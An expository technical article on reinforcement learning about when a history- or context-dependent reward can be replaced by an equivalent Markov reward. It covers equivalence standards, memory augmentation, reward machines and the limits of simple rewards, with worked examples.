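# When a context-dependent reward can be replaced by an equivalent simple reward

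## What makes a reward simple, and when two rewards are equivalent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. A designer supplies a rule that assigns a number to what the agent does, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that makes the total as large as possible. In the standard setting, the reward depends only on the agent's current situation and the action it takes there. Much of what people want does not fit this form, because the worth of an action can depend on what happened earlier, on whether some event has occurred, or on what someone has told the agent about its goal. A designer can sometimes replace such a reward with a standard one and get the same behaviour. Whether this is possible depends partly on the reward and partly on what counts as "the same behaviour".

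The question bears on the reward hypothesis, an assumption made throughout the field. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) attributes it to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman. The hypothesis is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. It is much stronger if that number may depend only on the present than if it may depend on the entire past.

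### The decision process

Researchers model the problem as a Markov decision process. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives it six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount rate γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. Everything except the reward makes up the environment.

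At each step the agent observes the state, acts, receives a reward and moves to the next state. The return is the total reward over a run, with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, or 9 if the rewards start one step later.

A policy is the agent's rule for acting. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) distinguish stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, from non-stationary policies, whose action probabilities may depend on the history, the sequence of states and actions so far. Transitions are random, and policies often are too, so we compare policies by expected return, the average return over all the runs a policy could produce. A policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher expected return. Several policies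 can be optimal, and if the reward does not depend on what the agent does, every policy is optimal.

### Simple and context-dependent rewards

A simple reward, called a Markov reward in the literature, is one fixed function of the current state and action. It does not depend on earlier states or actions, and there is no uncertainty about which function applies. Some definitions also let it depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate point out that this adds nothing within a single environment, because replacing the reward for each state and action with its average over the possible next states leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. That average depends on the transition probabilities, so the two versions can give different expected returns if those probabilities change.

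A reward is context-dependent if its value for the same state and action also depends on something else, such as the history, an event or an instruction. A second dose of a painkiller may help eight hours after the first but do harm ten minutes after it. Finishing a memo is worth something on an ordinary afternoon but nothing once the fire alarm has gone off. A courier should value the same stretch of motorway differently from yesterday if the dispatcher says that fuel matters more than speed today.

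All of these rewards are context-dependent only because the state omits the context. For example, a chess position doesn't show whether the king has moved, even though the right to castle depends on it. Adding a record of whether the king has moved would fix this, and a state with such a record added is called an augmented state. For now, we use the original state without augmentation.

There are two reasons to look for a simple replacement instead of giving the agent the history-based reward directly. First, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues doubt that general history-based rewards are reasonable to learn, because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. With two actions, there are more than a million possible action sequences of twenty steps. Second, the standard theory and algorithms assume simple rewards.

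### "Repeat" and "alternate"

Two small examples show most of what can happen. The environment has one state and two actions, a and b. The reward "repeat" is 1 when the action matches the previous one and 0 otherwise. The reward "alternate" is 1 when the action differs from the previous one and 0 otherwise. Both are 0 on the first step because there is no previous action.

Neither is a simple reward on this state, because the reward for a depends on what came before it. The table gives expected returns at γ = 0.9 and includes a simple reward for comparison.

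| Policy | "Repeat" | "Alternate" | Simple: 1 for a, 0 for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Always b | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b, a, b, … | 0 | 9 | 5.26 |
| Toss a fair coin at every step | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Toss a coin once, then stick with the result | 9 | 0 | 5 |

The last two rows compare choosing an action at random once and repeating it with choosing afresh at every step. Skalse and colleagues draw the same contrast with an agent in a hallway that goes left or right. Both ways of randomising earn the same under the simple reward, because each takes action a with probability one half at any given step. The same is true of every simple reward on a single state. The two ways earn very different amounts under "repeat" and "alternate", because those rewards depend on how one step relates to the next.

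### Standards of equivalence

The weakest condition for calling two rewards equivalent is that they share an optimal policy. A constant reward meets this condition with every reward that has an optimal policy. If the agent receives 0 whatever it does, every policy is optimal, including whichever policy is best for the other reward. Skalse and colleagues call a reward trivial when all policies have the same value under it.

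A simple reward is a substitute for a context-dependent one if every policy that is optimal for the simple reward is also optimal for the context-dependent one. An agent that maximises the substitute perfectly then does as well as possible on the original. The original may have other optimal policies that are not optimal for the substitute. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it is a substitute only if every policy is also optimal for the original.

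Optimal-set equivalence requires two rewards to have exactly the same set of optimal policies. Abel and colleagues describe comparison by optimal policies as the classical view, and they object that it leaves the quality of all other behaviour unspecified. Order equivalence answers this objection by requiring the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, prefer order equivalence because an algorithm is unlikely to find a truly optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that the algorithm does find.

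Order equivalence implies optimal-set equivalence, and a simple reward that is optimal-set equivalent to the original is always a substitute for it. Neither converse holds, because a substitute may leave out some of the original's optimal policies, and two rewards with the same optimal policies may rank the other policies differently. For example, in a single state with three actions, one reward might assign them 1, 0.5 and 0, while another assigns them 1, 0 and 0.5. Both rewards make the first action the only optimal choice, but they rank the other two in opposite orders.

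With one state and two actions, simple rewards that have the same optimal policies also rank all policies the same way. Either a has the higher reward, or b does, or their rewards are equal, and this determines the whole ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that in every other environment, some pair of simple rewards has the same optimal policies but different rankings.

The rule can fail even here when rewards depend on context. Suppose a always gives a reward of 1, while b gives 0.8 if it follows another b and 0 otherwise. "Always a" is still the only optimal policy, so this reward is optimal-set equivalent to the simple one that gives 1 for a and 0 for b. But at γ = 0.9, "always b" has a return of 7.2, while the sequence a, b, a, b, … has a return of 5.26. Any simple reward that favours a ranks these two in the opposite order.

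### What a designer can change without changing the ranking

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the ranking of policies. Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), added a less obvious case, now known as potential shaping. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward on every move. Over a run, the additions cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(starting state), which no action can affect. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of change can make the agent's behaviour suboptimal in some environment.

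Skalse and Abate show that, in a single known environment, two simple rewards rank all policies alike exactly when you can turn one into the other by combining positive scaling, potential shaping, and moving reward among the possible next states without changing the average for any state and action. Adding a constant is potential shaping with the same Φ everywhere.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows when a term can be added to any reward without changing which policies are optimal. This holds exactly when adding the term preserves the ranking of all policies, or equivalently, when every policy is optimal under the added term alone. So a designer who wants a term that is safe to add to any reward doesn't need to choose between optimal-set and order equivalence. The choice matters when comparing two particular rewards, such as a context-dependent reward and its proposed replacement.

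### One environment or all of them

Each standard has a local and a global version, since two rewards may be equivalent in one environment but not in another. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) uses a global version of optimal-set equivalence, which requires the rewards to produce the same optimal policies for all transition functions and all starting-state distributions.

Rewards that are locally equivalent can be far from globally equivalent, as an example by Skalse and Abate shows. An agent moves on a grid with a slippery floor. If it tries to go right, it lands to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another gives −3 for a move straight to the right and 3 for each diagonal move to the right,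 with the signs reversed on the left. An attempt to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards, since (−3 + 3 + 3)/3 = 1, and an attempt to go up or down earns 0 on average, so the two are order equivalent on this floor. If the agent instead always lands where it aims, the rewards become opposites, with going right best under the first and going left best under the second.

Changing the discount rate can cause the same kind of problem. Skalse and Abate consider an agent that can travel from a start to a goal either directly or through a middle state. Suppose the agent gets 90 extra reward for entering the middle state and loses 100 for leaving it. The penalty comes one step after the bonus, so at γ = 0.9 it is worth 90 at the start and cancels the bonus. At γ = 0.8 it is worth only 80, so the detour gains 10. If the bonus and penalty are scaled up together, this distortion can outweigh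 everything else in the reward.

### Applying the standards to the examples

The earlier simple reward, which gives 1 for a and 0 for b, is a substitute for "repeat". Its only optimal policy is "always a", which earns 9 under "repeat", the maximum. The reward that gives 1 for b and 0 for a is also a substitute. Neither is optimal-set equivalent to "repeat", because "always a" and "always b" are both optimal under "repeat" and each substitute makes only one of them optimal.

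No choice of rewards r(a) and r(b) for the two actions makes both "always a" and "always b" optimal without making every other policy optimal too. "Always a" earns r(a)/(1 − γ) and "always b" earns r(b)/(1 − γ), so both are optimal only if r(a) = r(b). The reward is then constant and every policy is optimal, including strict alternation, which earns nothing under "repeat". In general, as Skalse and Abate note, the optimal stationary policies of a simple reward are exactly those that choose, or randomise, among the optimal actions in each state. So if a and b are both optimal in a state, every mixture of them is too.

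The same pattern appears in larger environments. Abel and colleagues consider the task "always move the same direction" on a grid, where the state records only the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no simple reward makes those four strictly better than all others. In another version, a robot must circle an obstacle, either clockwise or counterclockwise. They attribute the difficulty to the fact that whether a single clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going. As with "repeat", the problem is much easier if the designer will settle for clockwise alone.

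"Alternate" is a worse case, because no simple reward on the single state can replace it. If r(a) is larger than r(b), the agent plays a forever and earns 0, the lowest possible return under "alternate". The same happens with b if r(b) is larger. If the two are equal, alternation is optimal, but so is every other policy, so the constant reward is not a substitute. The only standard "alternate" meets is sharing one optimal policy with a simple reward, which every reward with an optimal policy does.

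Alternation needs memory. Skalse and Abate observe that some stationary policy always maximises the expected return of a simple reward, while other objectives may require a policy that keeps track of the past. Even if we consider only stationary policies, "alternate" has no equivalent simple reward. The best stationary policy flips a fair coin at every step, with a return of 4.5, and only a constant simple reward makes that policy optimal.

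These conclusions hold for every γ between 0 and 1. A simple reward for playing a can replace "repeat" in any environment where a is always available, since an agent that always plays a always repeats itself. Whether a simple reward can replace "alternate" depends on the transitions. Suppose the state is the colour of a lamp that switches between red and green at every step, whatever the agent does. A simple reward for playing a on red and b on green then makes the agent alternate at every step.

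The literature contains five answers to the question of when a context-dependent reward has an equivalent simple reward. On one view, it always does if the state includes the last action, or whatever else the reward depends on. Others keep the state fixed and prove that some conditional rewards have no simple equivalent. Researchers drawing on decision theory start from the preferences behind the reward and ask which axioms of rational choice would force it to be simple. For an agent that learns about its goal over time, the answer depends on whether its actions can influence what it learns. A fifth answer is that equivalence is too easy to achieve to be informative, since almost any behaviour is optimal for some reward.

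## The view that added memory always makes a reward simple

If the state includes whatever record of the past the reward needs, the reward is a fixed function of the augmented state and the action. On this view, added memory makes "alternate" simple, along with any other reward that a designer can compute from the history.

The proof behind this view comes from *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), in which Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove studied processes whose transitions depend only on the current state but whose rewards depend on the whole sequence of states so far. These are called non-Markovian reward decision processes. In one example, a robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone has recently asked for it. The standard planning algorithms could not handle such a reward, so Bacchus and his colleagues looked for an equivalent process that the algorithms could handle.

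### When two decision processes are equivalent

Their method replaces the original process with a larger one, an expansion. Each extended state consists of an original state and a label that summarises the relevant past. An expansion has to meet three conditions:

1. Every original state has one designated starting version, whose label stands for an empty past.
2. If an action leads from s to s′ with probability p in the original process, then from every extended version of s the same action leads with probability p to exactly one extended version of s′.
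3. Take any possible sequence of states in the original, and the matching sequence of extended states from the designated start. The reward for the last extended state equals the reward that the original process gives for the whole sequence.

The proof relies on matching histories. By the second condition, the starting state and the observed moves leave only one possible label at each step, so every history in the original matches exactly one history in the expansion. The two have the same probability and, by the third condition, the same rewards. A policy that looks only at the extended state is therefore a history-based policy for the original process, with the same expected return. Any history-based policy for the original also runs unchanged in the expansion. Because the expansion has a simple reward, some policy that looks only at the extended state does at least as well there as every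 history-based policy, so it is also optimal in the original.

This is a strong form of equivalence because all the returns match, so the new reward ranks every history-based policy exactly as the old one did. But the new reward is simple on the state with added memory. On the single original state, "alternate" still has no equivalent simple reward.

Taken literally, the claim that memory always works is also too easy to satisfy, because the designer can use the entire history as the label. Any reward that depends on history then becomes simple, as when the state of a language model is all the text so far. But no extended state occurs twice in a run, and there are as many extended states as histories. Bacchus and colleagues point out that some rewards need only one bit of history, while this method would store an unlimited amount. It is therefore more useful to ask how small the record can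 be.

### Two constructions

For "alternate", the record is the last action.

| Last action | Reward for a | Reward for b |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 |

The agent can now start with either action and then alternate, for a return of 9 at γ = 0.9, as before. The designer could drop the first row by setting the record to b at the start. The record would then fit in one bit, but an agent that starts with a would earn 10 and one that starts with b would earn 9. That reward is still a substitute, since its only optimal policy is also optimal under "alternate". But it is not optimal-set equivalent, because starting with b and alternating is no longer optimal.

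Swapping the 0s and 1s in the last two rows gives "repeat". "Always a" and "always b" are then both optimal, but strict alternation is not. No simple reward on the single state could produce this result.

Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, give an example in which only the first achievement of a goal earns a reward. Suppose the goal is for a robot to reach a delivery point. When the robot is away from the point, one action gets it there with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.5. Once there, it can stay or go. The first arrival earns a reward of 1, and later arrivals earn nothing.

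Adding one bit that records whether the robot has arrived before turns the two states into four. The robot gets a reward only in the state where it is at the delivery point for the first time. If it stays there, it moves to the state for the same place that gives no reward. The optimal policy is to use the more reliable action until the robot arrives, after which its actions don't affect the total reward.

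In this case the designer didn't need the bit. A simple reward of 1 for every step at the delivery point makes the robot use the more reliable action and then stay put, which is also optimal for the original reward. The simple reward is therefore a substitute, even though its returns are far too high. The difference between the two rewards matters when the robot has other work to do. Under the simple reward, it may stay at the delivery point because it earns more reward with every step there. With the bit, the designer can add a reward for the other work and the robot will move on.

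### From formulas to automata

Building such records by hand is hard for realistic tasks. Thiébaux and colleagues describe a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, visit the rooms of a ward in a given order, and answer requests in time. One can instead write the condition as a formula and have a program compute what to record.

Bacchus and colleagues use a temporal logic, which adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Their operators refer only to the past, such as "previously", "once" and "since". The formula for a first delivery is true when a delivery is happening now and none happened at any earlier step. The designer attaches a number to each formula, and at every step the agent receives the sum of the numbers attached to the true formulas. Three formulas can then give more reward for faster service. One is true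 if the coffee arrives one step after the request, another if it arrives within two steps, and the third if it arrives within three. Coffee that arrives after one step earns all three rewards.

A finite record is enough because each operator can be evaluated from what is true now and what was true one step ago. For example, "f since g" is true now if g is true now, or if f is true now and "f since g" was true one step ago. So the agent only has to remember which parts of the formula were true at the last step. A formula with L parts needs at most 2^L labels per state, however long the run is.

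This logic can't express every condition that a finite record can track. Thiébaux and colleagues note that it can't express "an even number of steps", although one bit is enough to track that. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces*, use a logic that can express all such conditions. Its formulas describe finite runs, which suits rewards because the history at any step is finite.

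They translate each formula into an automaton, a device with finitely many internal states. At each step, the automaton reads the environment's state and the agent's action and updates its internal state. It is in an accepting state when the history so far satisfies the formula. The automata run alongside the environment, and the extended state consists of the environment's state and the current state of each automaton. Whenever an automaton reaches an accepting state, the agent receives the reward attached to its formula. The resulting process is equivalent to the original in the sense of Bacchus and colleagues.

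The same method works for a reward given for the whole run. The designer adds a "stop" action that ends the run, and the formulas produce a reward only when the agent has taken it.

Finite memory is not always enough. Suppose that, in the environment with one state and two actions, the agent earns 1 whenever it has played a and b equally often. The reward depends on the difference between the two counts, which can grow without bound, so no finite automaton can track it. Adding this difference to the state makes the reward simple, but the number of states becomes infinite.

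Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Machines*, let the designer specify the device directly. A reward machine has a finite number of internal states and takes as input events, such as "coffee collected" or "alarm sounded", that a detector picks out in the environment. Each event can move the machine to a new internal state, and the machine determines which reward applies next. The fire alarm example needs two internal states, one in which finishing the memo earns reward and one in which it doesn't. The courier also needs two, one for speed and one for fuel. The dispatcher's message switches between them, since this view treats an instruction as one more event to record.

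Reward machines can also speed up learning. The agent knows how the machine works, so after a single step in the environment it can calculate what reward it would have received in each of the machine's other internal states, and learn from those rewards too.

### Finding the smallest memory

Two histories that end in the same state can share a label if every possible continuation produces the same rewards after both. Merging all such histories gives the smallest memory that preserves every reward.

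Bacchus and colleagues illustrate this with a reward given when Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. If P and Q are the only facts about the environment, there are four original states. Recording whether P was true at each of the last two steps would give each state four labels, making 16 extended states. But when Q is false now, it doesn't matter whether P was true two steps ago. The two states where Q is false therefore need only two labels each, so 12 extended states are enough. If the designer has already built a larger process, they can shrink it with a variant of the standard method for minimising automata, in time polynomial in the size of that process.

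Thiébaux and colleagues merge histories while building the process. They label each state with a formula describing which future events should still earn a reward, and rewrite it after every step. If the reward is for the first delivery, the formula stays the same until that delivery and then reduces to "true", because nothing is left to reward. Two extended states are the same if they have the same original state, the same immediate reward and logically equivalent formulas. The method requires formulas under which a reward never depends on the future, which rules out "give a reward now if P will be true next".

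The process it produces is the smallest possible without looking ahead, but looking ahead can shrink it further. In one of their examples, the agent can enter a state after which the condition for the reward can never be met, so nothing more needs to be remembered. Finding such states in advance can take time exponential in the length of the formulas.

Brafman and colleagues claim that their extended process is minimal if each automaton is. Their proof compares only the states of the automata and assumes that each formula needs separate tracking. Suppose one formula gives a reward of 1 at every step after a delivery and another gives a reward of 1 at every step before it. The total reward is always 1, so the agent needs no memory, but their construction still records whether the delivery has happened. Their process is the smallest that tracks every formula, but a smaller one can sometimes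 give the right rewards.

Two papers from July 2026 prove stronger results about minimal memory, each for a particular class of problems. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) considers a decision maker whose preferences depend on past consumption, for example through habit. Haskell merges two histories into one "preference-augmented state" if they end in the same physical state, the decision maker is indifferent between them under every plan for the future, and they remain equivalent after every possible next step. Any other record that supports step-by-step evaluation of these preferences must make at least the same distinctions.

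The theorem assumes that the number of periods is finite and that the preferences satisfy six axioms. One axiom requires consistency over time, so a plan that is at least as good as another in every possible next state must also be at least as good now. Another requires that the ranking of risky futures not depend on current consumption. A richness condition also requires every risky future to have an equally good future without risk that the decision maker could actually face. For optimal policies to carry over, the available choices must depend only on the merged state. If two histories leave someone with the same tastes but different budgets, the state must also include the budget.

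Even with all these assumptions, Haskell's result does not guarantee a simple reward. A plan's value comes from one function that combines current consumption with the value of the future, and another that evaluates risk. The first need not be a sum, nor the second an expected value. The merged state lets the decision maker plan one step at a time, but adding memory removes only the dependence on the past. Bacchus and colleagues got a simple reward because they assumed that the goal was an expected discounted sum.

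*Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies processes that are always in one of n hidden modes. The agent's rewards depend on both the observation it sees and the current mode, but the mode does not affect which observation comes next. Each visible move rearranges the modes in a fixed way, so an agent that knows the starting mode can work out the current one.

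The algorithm first groups the modes that give the same reward for every action. It then splits any group in which some move sends two members to different groups, until no more splits are necessary. The resulting groups are the coarsest that preserve all rewards and transitions. The memory must have as many values as the largest number of groups at any one observation. In one test environment, this reduced 216 states to 25, and merging any two of the 25 broke the equivalence.

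They also show that counting events is sometimes not enough, because their order can matter. Suppose there are three modes. One loop through the environment swaps modes 1 and 2, while another moves 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. From mode 1, taking the first loop and then the second ends in mode 3, but the opposite order ends in mode 1. An agent that only counts loops can't tell these histories apart, but one with a three-value memory can.

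In one such experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared agents that had the same learning algorithm and differed only in their memory. They tested the agents on pairs of histories with the same loop counts in different orders. The agent that counted loops was right 34% of the time, close to the one in three expected by chance. An agent that stored the complete sequence of loops had all the information it needed, but it had more than 1,000 memory states to learn about and was right only 50% of the time. The agent with three memory values was always right. The environment was small and built to have this structure, and the successful agent first used 216 interactions with a simulator that could restore earlier hidden states. Still, the result supports the doubts that Abel, Dabney and colleagues had raised about learning directly from full histories.

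A memory that preserves every reward can be larger than an agent needs to act well. Zhang and colleagues prove that no smaller memory allows optimal behaviour, but only for cases where the agent can reach every group and no two groups at the same observation share an optimal action. The first-delivery example fails the second condition, since reproducing its rewards takes one bit of memory but acting optimally takes none.

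### How fast the memory grows

Suppose a reward depends on ten questions of the form "has this ever happened?" If the answers are independent and all of them affect later rewards, the agent needs ten bits of memory, which multiplies the number of states by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An environment with 5,000 states then has over five million. Each additional question doubles the total.

A single short condition can require just as many labels. To reward the agent when a door was open exactly ten steps ago, the record must show whether it was open at each of the last ten steps, which again takes up to 1,024 labels. Bacchus and colleagues give this type of condition as an example where an optimal policy needs exponentially many distinctions. Translating formulas into automata can be worse still. Brafman and colleagues give a worst case doubly exponential in the length of the formula, although they say the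 automata are usually manageable in practice.

Some planning methods limit the added work by building only the extended states that the agent might reach, and others by working with the separate bits without listing every combination. The number of states also grows much less than with full histories, since ten bits give 1,024 labels however long the run is.

Learning can also be hard even when the record is small. Brafman and colleagues note that the agent may receive no reward until a long sequence is complete, so it gets little guidance before then. They suggest using the automaton to give partial rewards earlier.

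### When the agent cannot observe the condition

In the construction of Bacchus and colleagues, the agent can always work out the current label because it observes every state. It can't always do this if the reward depends on something it doesn't observe. Suppose finishing a memo is worth 1 unless the fire alarm has gone off, and the agent can't hear the alarm. If there is a 5% chance of the alarm going off at each step, the memo is worth 0.95^t on average after t steps. The designer can restore a simple reward by including in the state the probability that the alarm has gone off.

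Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for their processes, assuming that the agent does not see its rewards during the run. If the agent doesn't know which group the hidden mode belongs to, the current observation and a probability for each group form a sufficient state. But these probabilities may take infinitely many values, and the agent needs an accurate model to calculate them. It may also earn less than an agent that could observe the group directly, since the augmented state contains only an estimate of the group.

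The designer may also not know what to record. Zhang and colleagues construct two processes that need different records but produce identical data under the same behaviour, because the agent never takes the action that would reveal the difference. The designer cannot tell which process is the real one by collecting more of this data. If the designer can return to the same hidden state and repeat tests whose reference results are known, the chance of misidentifying the group falls exponentially with the number of repetitions.

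### Conditions on endless runs

Some goals, such as "never enter the server room" or "keep returning to the charger", concern a run that never ends. No finite history can show that the agent has achieved either one. The usual aim is to maximise the probability that the endless run satisfies the condition. A finite automaton can supply the memory needed to track these conditions too, so the difficulty comes from the discounting.

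Suppose an agent has to stay out of the server room and can choose between two plans. The first has a 10% chance of taking it into the room immediately, and otherwise keeps it out forever. The second keeps it out for 22 steps and then certainly takes it in. The first plan succeeds with probability 0.9, while the second always fails. But if the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step before it first enters the room, then at γ = 0.9 the first plan has an expected return of 9 and the second about 9.02, so the agent prefers the second.

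Raising γ to 0.99 fixes this case, since the returns become 90 and about 20, but a longer delay before the failure brings the problem back. Changing the rewards doesn't help either, as long as they are bounded. With a fixed discount rate, a sufficiently distant failure barely lowers the return, so it counts for less than a small chance of failing now.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for some temporal-logic goals, no reward machine with discounted rewards gives the right optimal policies in every environment. For a goal like avoiding the server room, a high enough γ can work if the designer knows the environment and it has finitely many states, but choosing that γ requires knowing how long the relevant delays are.

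Learning such goals is difficult however the designer expresses them. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022) prove that an algorithm can guarantee, with high probability, a nearly optimal policy after a limited number of interactions only for goals whose success or failure is decided within a fixed number of steps. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each step makes eventual failure certain on an endless run, but the failure may never occur in a limited number of trials.

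The alternative is to maximise the long-run average reward per step, without discounting. In the server-room example, the averages are 0.9 and 0, which match the probabilities of success. But a poorly chosen reward can still favour the wrong plan. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each visit to the charger. A plan that has a 60% chance of visiting it every second step, and otherwise never visits it again, averages 0.3. A plan that is certain to visit it every tenth step averages only 0.1, even though it is the only one sure to achieve the goal.

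Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation to Average Rewards*, prove that for every goal a finite automaton can express, there is a finite-memory reward machine whose average-reward optimal policies are also optimal for the goal. So for these goals, memory is enough only if the designer also changes the definition of return. The designer needs to know the environment's states and actions but not its transition probabilities. Le and colleagues also show that an agent can learn an optimal policy in the limit by solving a series of discounted problems with γ approaching 1. Consistent with the result of Yang and colleagues, this method does not guarantee how good the policy will be after any fixed number of steps.

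## The view that some conditional rewards have no simple equivalent

Adding a record of the past makes a reward simple only if the agent has access to that record. A designer often can't arrange this, because someone else built the agent or because the agent's sensors and memory limit what it can represent. Abel and colleagues therefore take the states and actions as given. They treat reward as a language for telling an agent what to do, and point out that the designer may know far more about the task than the agent can perceive. Holding the state fixed also shows which goals need extra memory.

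### Which policies can be optimal together

Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for a set of stationary policies to be the optimal set of some simple reward. Each state must have at least one approved action, and the set must contain exactly the policies that take only approved actions. So the actions approved in one state can't depend on the agent's choice in another.

Such lists are enough because the designer can give a reward of 0 for every approved action and −1 for every other action. A policy that keeps to the lists then earns 0, the maximum. A policy that sometimes takes an unapproved action in some state has a negative expected return from that state, so it is not optimal.

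For the other direction, take any simple reward. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, which is the same for every optimal policy. The approved actions in s are those with the highest Q*. Taking any other action loses expected return that the agent can't recover later, because Q* already includes the best possible continuation. Taking only approved actions loses none, so the optimal policies are exactly those that keep to the lists of approved actions.

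The proof requires a policy to be optimal from every state. If the agent never reaches some state, what it would do there doesn't affect its expected return from the start, so policies that differ only there are tied.

The condition implies that a designer who wants one particular deterministic policy can always make it the only optimal one. When several policies are acceptable, it is not always possible to make them the only optimal ones. For the earlier task "always go in the same direction", every cell's list must contain all four directions. On a three-by-three grid, 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies choose only actions on those lists, including unacceptable ones that go back and forth between two cells.

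A simple reward cannot require randomness, for the same reason. If the agent should play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, all three moves must be approved, so always playing rock is also optimal.

Few sets of policies meet the condition. An environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies, which form 3,240 pairs. The lists of approved actions allow exactly two deterministic policies only when one state has two approved actions and each of the others has one, so only 324 pairs, or one in ten, qualify. Of the 85,320 sets of three policies, only 108 qualify. No set of five does, because the number of policies is the product of the lengths of the lists, and no product of 1s, 2s and 3s equals five.

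### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues consider three ways for a designer to specify a task. The first is to divide the deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The second is to rank policies, possibly leaving some pairs unranked. The expected returns must then agree with every comparison in the ranking. The third is to rank runs of a fixed length. Their example is a task where the agent should reach the goal safely in fewer than thirty steps or, failing that, reach a subgoal in fewer than twenty.

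They prove that each kind includes tasks that no simple reward fits, and one small example is enough to show this for all three. It has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. The lamp that switches between red and green at every step is a suitable environment. The agent can play a on red and b on green, or the reverse, so the task is a version of "alternate". The table shows the four deterministic policies, with the lamp starting on red and γ = 0.9. The last column is the number of times the agent plays b, with later steps discounted.

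| On red | On green | Acceptable? | Discounted count of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | No | 0 |
| a | b | Yes | 4.74 |
| b | a | Yes | 5.26 |
| b | b | No | 10 |

If both acceptable policies are optimal, both actions are on the list for red and both are on the list for green. The other two policies are then optimal as well.

Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which the acceptable policies can have different returns as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy. No simple reward meets this standard for the lamp task either. A policy's return is the sum of what it earns on red and what it earns on green. The two acceptable policies between them play each action once on each colour, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The two pairs therefore have the same total return, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable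 ones. Abel and colleagues note that no other choice of transitions or discount rate would change this.

The looser standard does help with some other tasks. Suppose the only unacceptable policy is to play b on both colours. A reward of 1 for a and 0 for b gives the three acceptable policies returns of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and the unacceptable one a return of 0. No simple reward makes exactly those three policies optimal, because they use both actions on both colours, so a reward that made all three optimal would make the unacceptable policy optimal too.

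As with "repeat", the designer can also settle for a substitute, such as the earlier reward for playing a on red and b on green.

### Testing whether a reward exists

A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each state and action. The weights are the policy's discounted frequencies, which measure how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Once the designer knows the environment, these frequencies are fixed numbers, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards.

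Abel and colleagues use linear programming to find the rewards that satisfy these inequalities by the largest possible margin. If the margin is positive, the algorithm returns a suitable reward; otherwise, none exists.

The algorithm needs to compare the acceptable policies only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. With four states and three actions, each policy differs from eight others in this way, so two acceptable policies have at most 16 neighbours, out of 79 unacceptable policies. This is enough because changing the action in one state at a time can improve any suboptimal policy until it is optimal. If every acceptable policy is better than every neighbour, such improvements can't turn an acceptable policy into an unacceptable one, so the optimal policy must be acceptable. A series of improvements from an unacceptable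 policy to the optimal one must then pass through a neighbour, so the unacceptable policy is no better than that neighbour and is therefore worse than every acceptable policy.

The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the full task description, but that description can be very long. Twenty states and two actions give more than a million deterministic policies, and a ranking might include all of them. The result also requires that rewards can take any numerical value. If the designer can use only 0 and 1, deciding whether a reward fits a ranking of policies is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

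The designer can also look for one reward that works in several environments by combining their inequalities. Even if a suitable reward exists for each environment, there may not be one that works in all of them. Suppose the agent should play a in state 1 and b in state 2. In one environment, a keeps the agent in its current state and b moves it to the other, while in the second environment the effects are reversed. If the reward depends only on the state, the first environment requires a higher reward in state 1 and the second requires a higher reward in state 2. This conflict disappears if the reward can also depend on the action, though Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts would remain.

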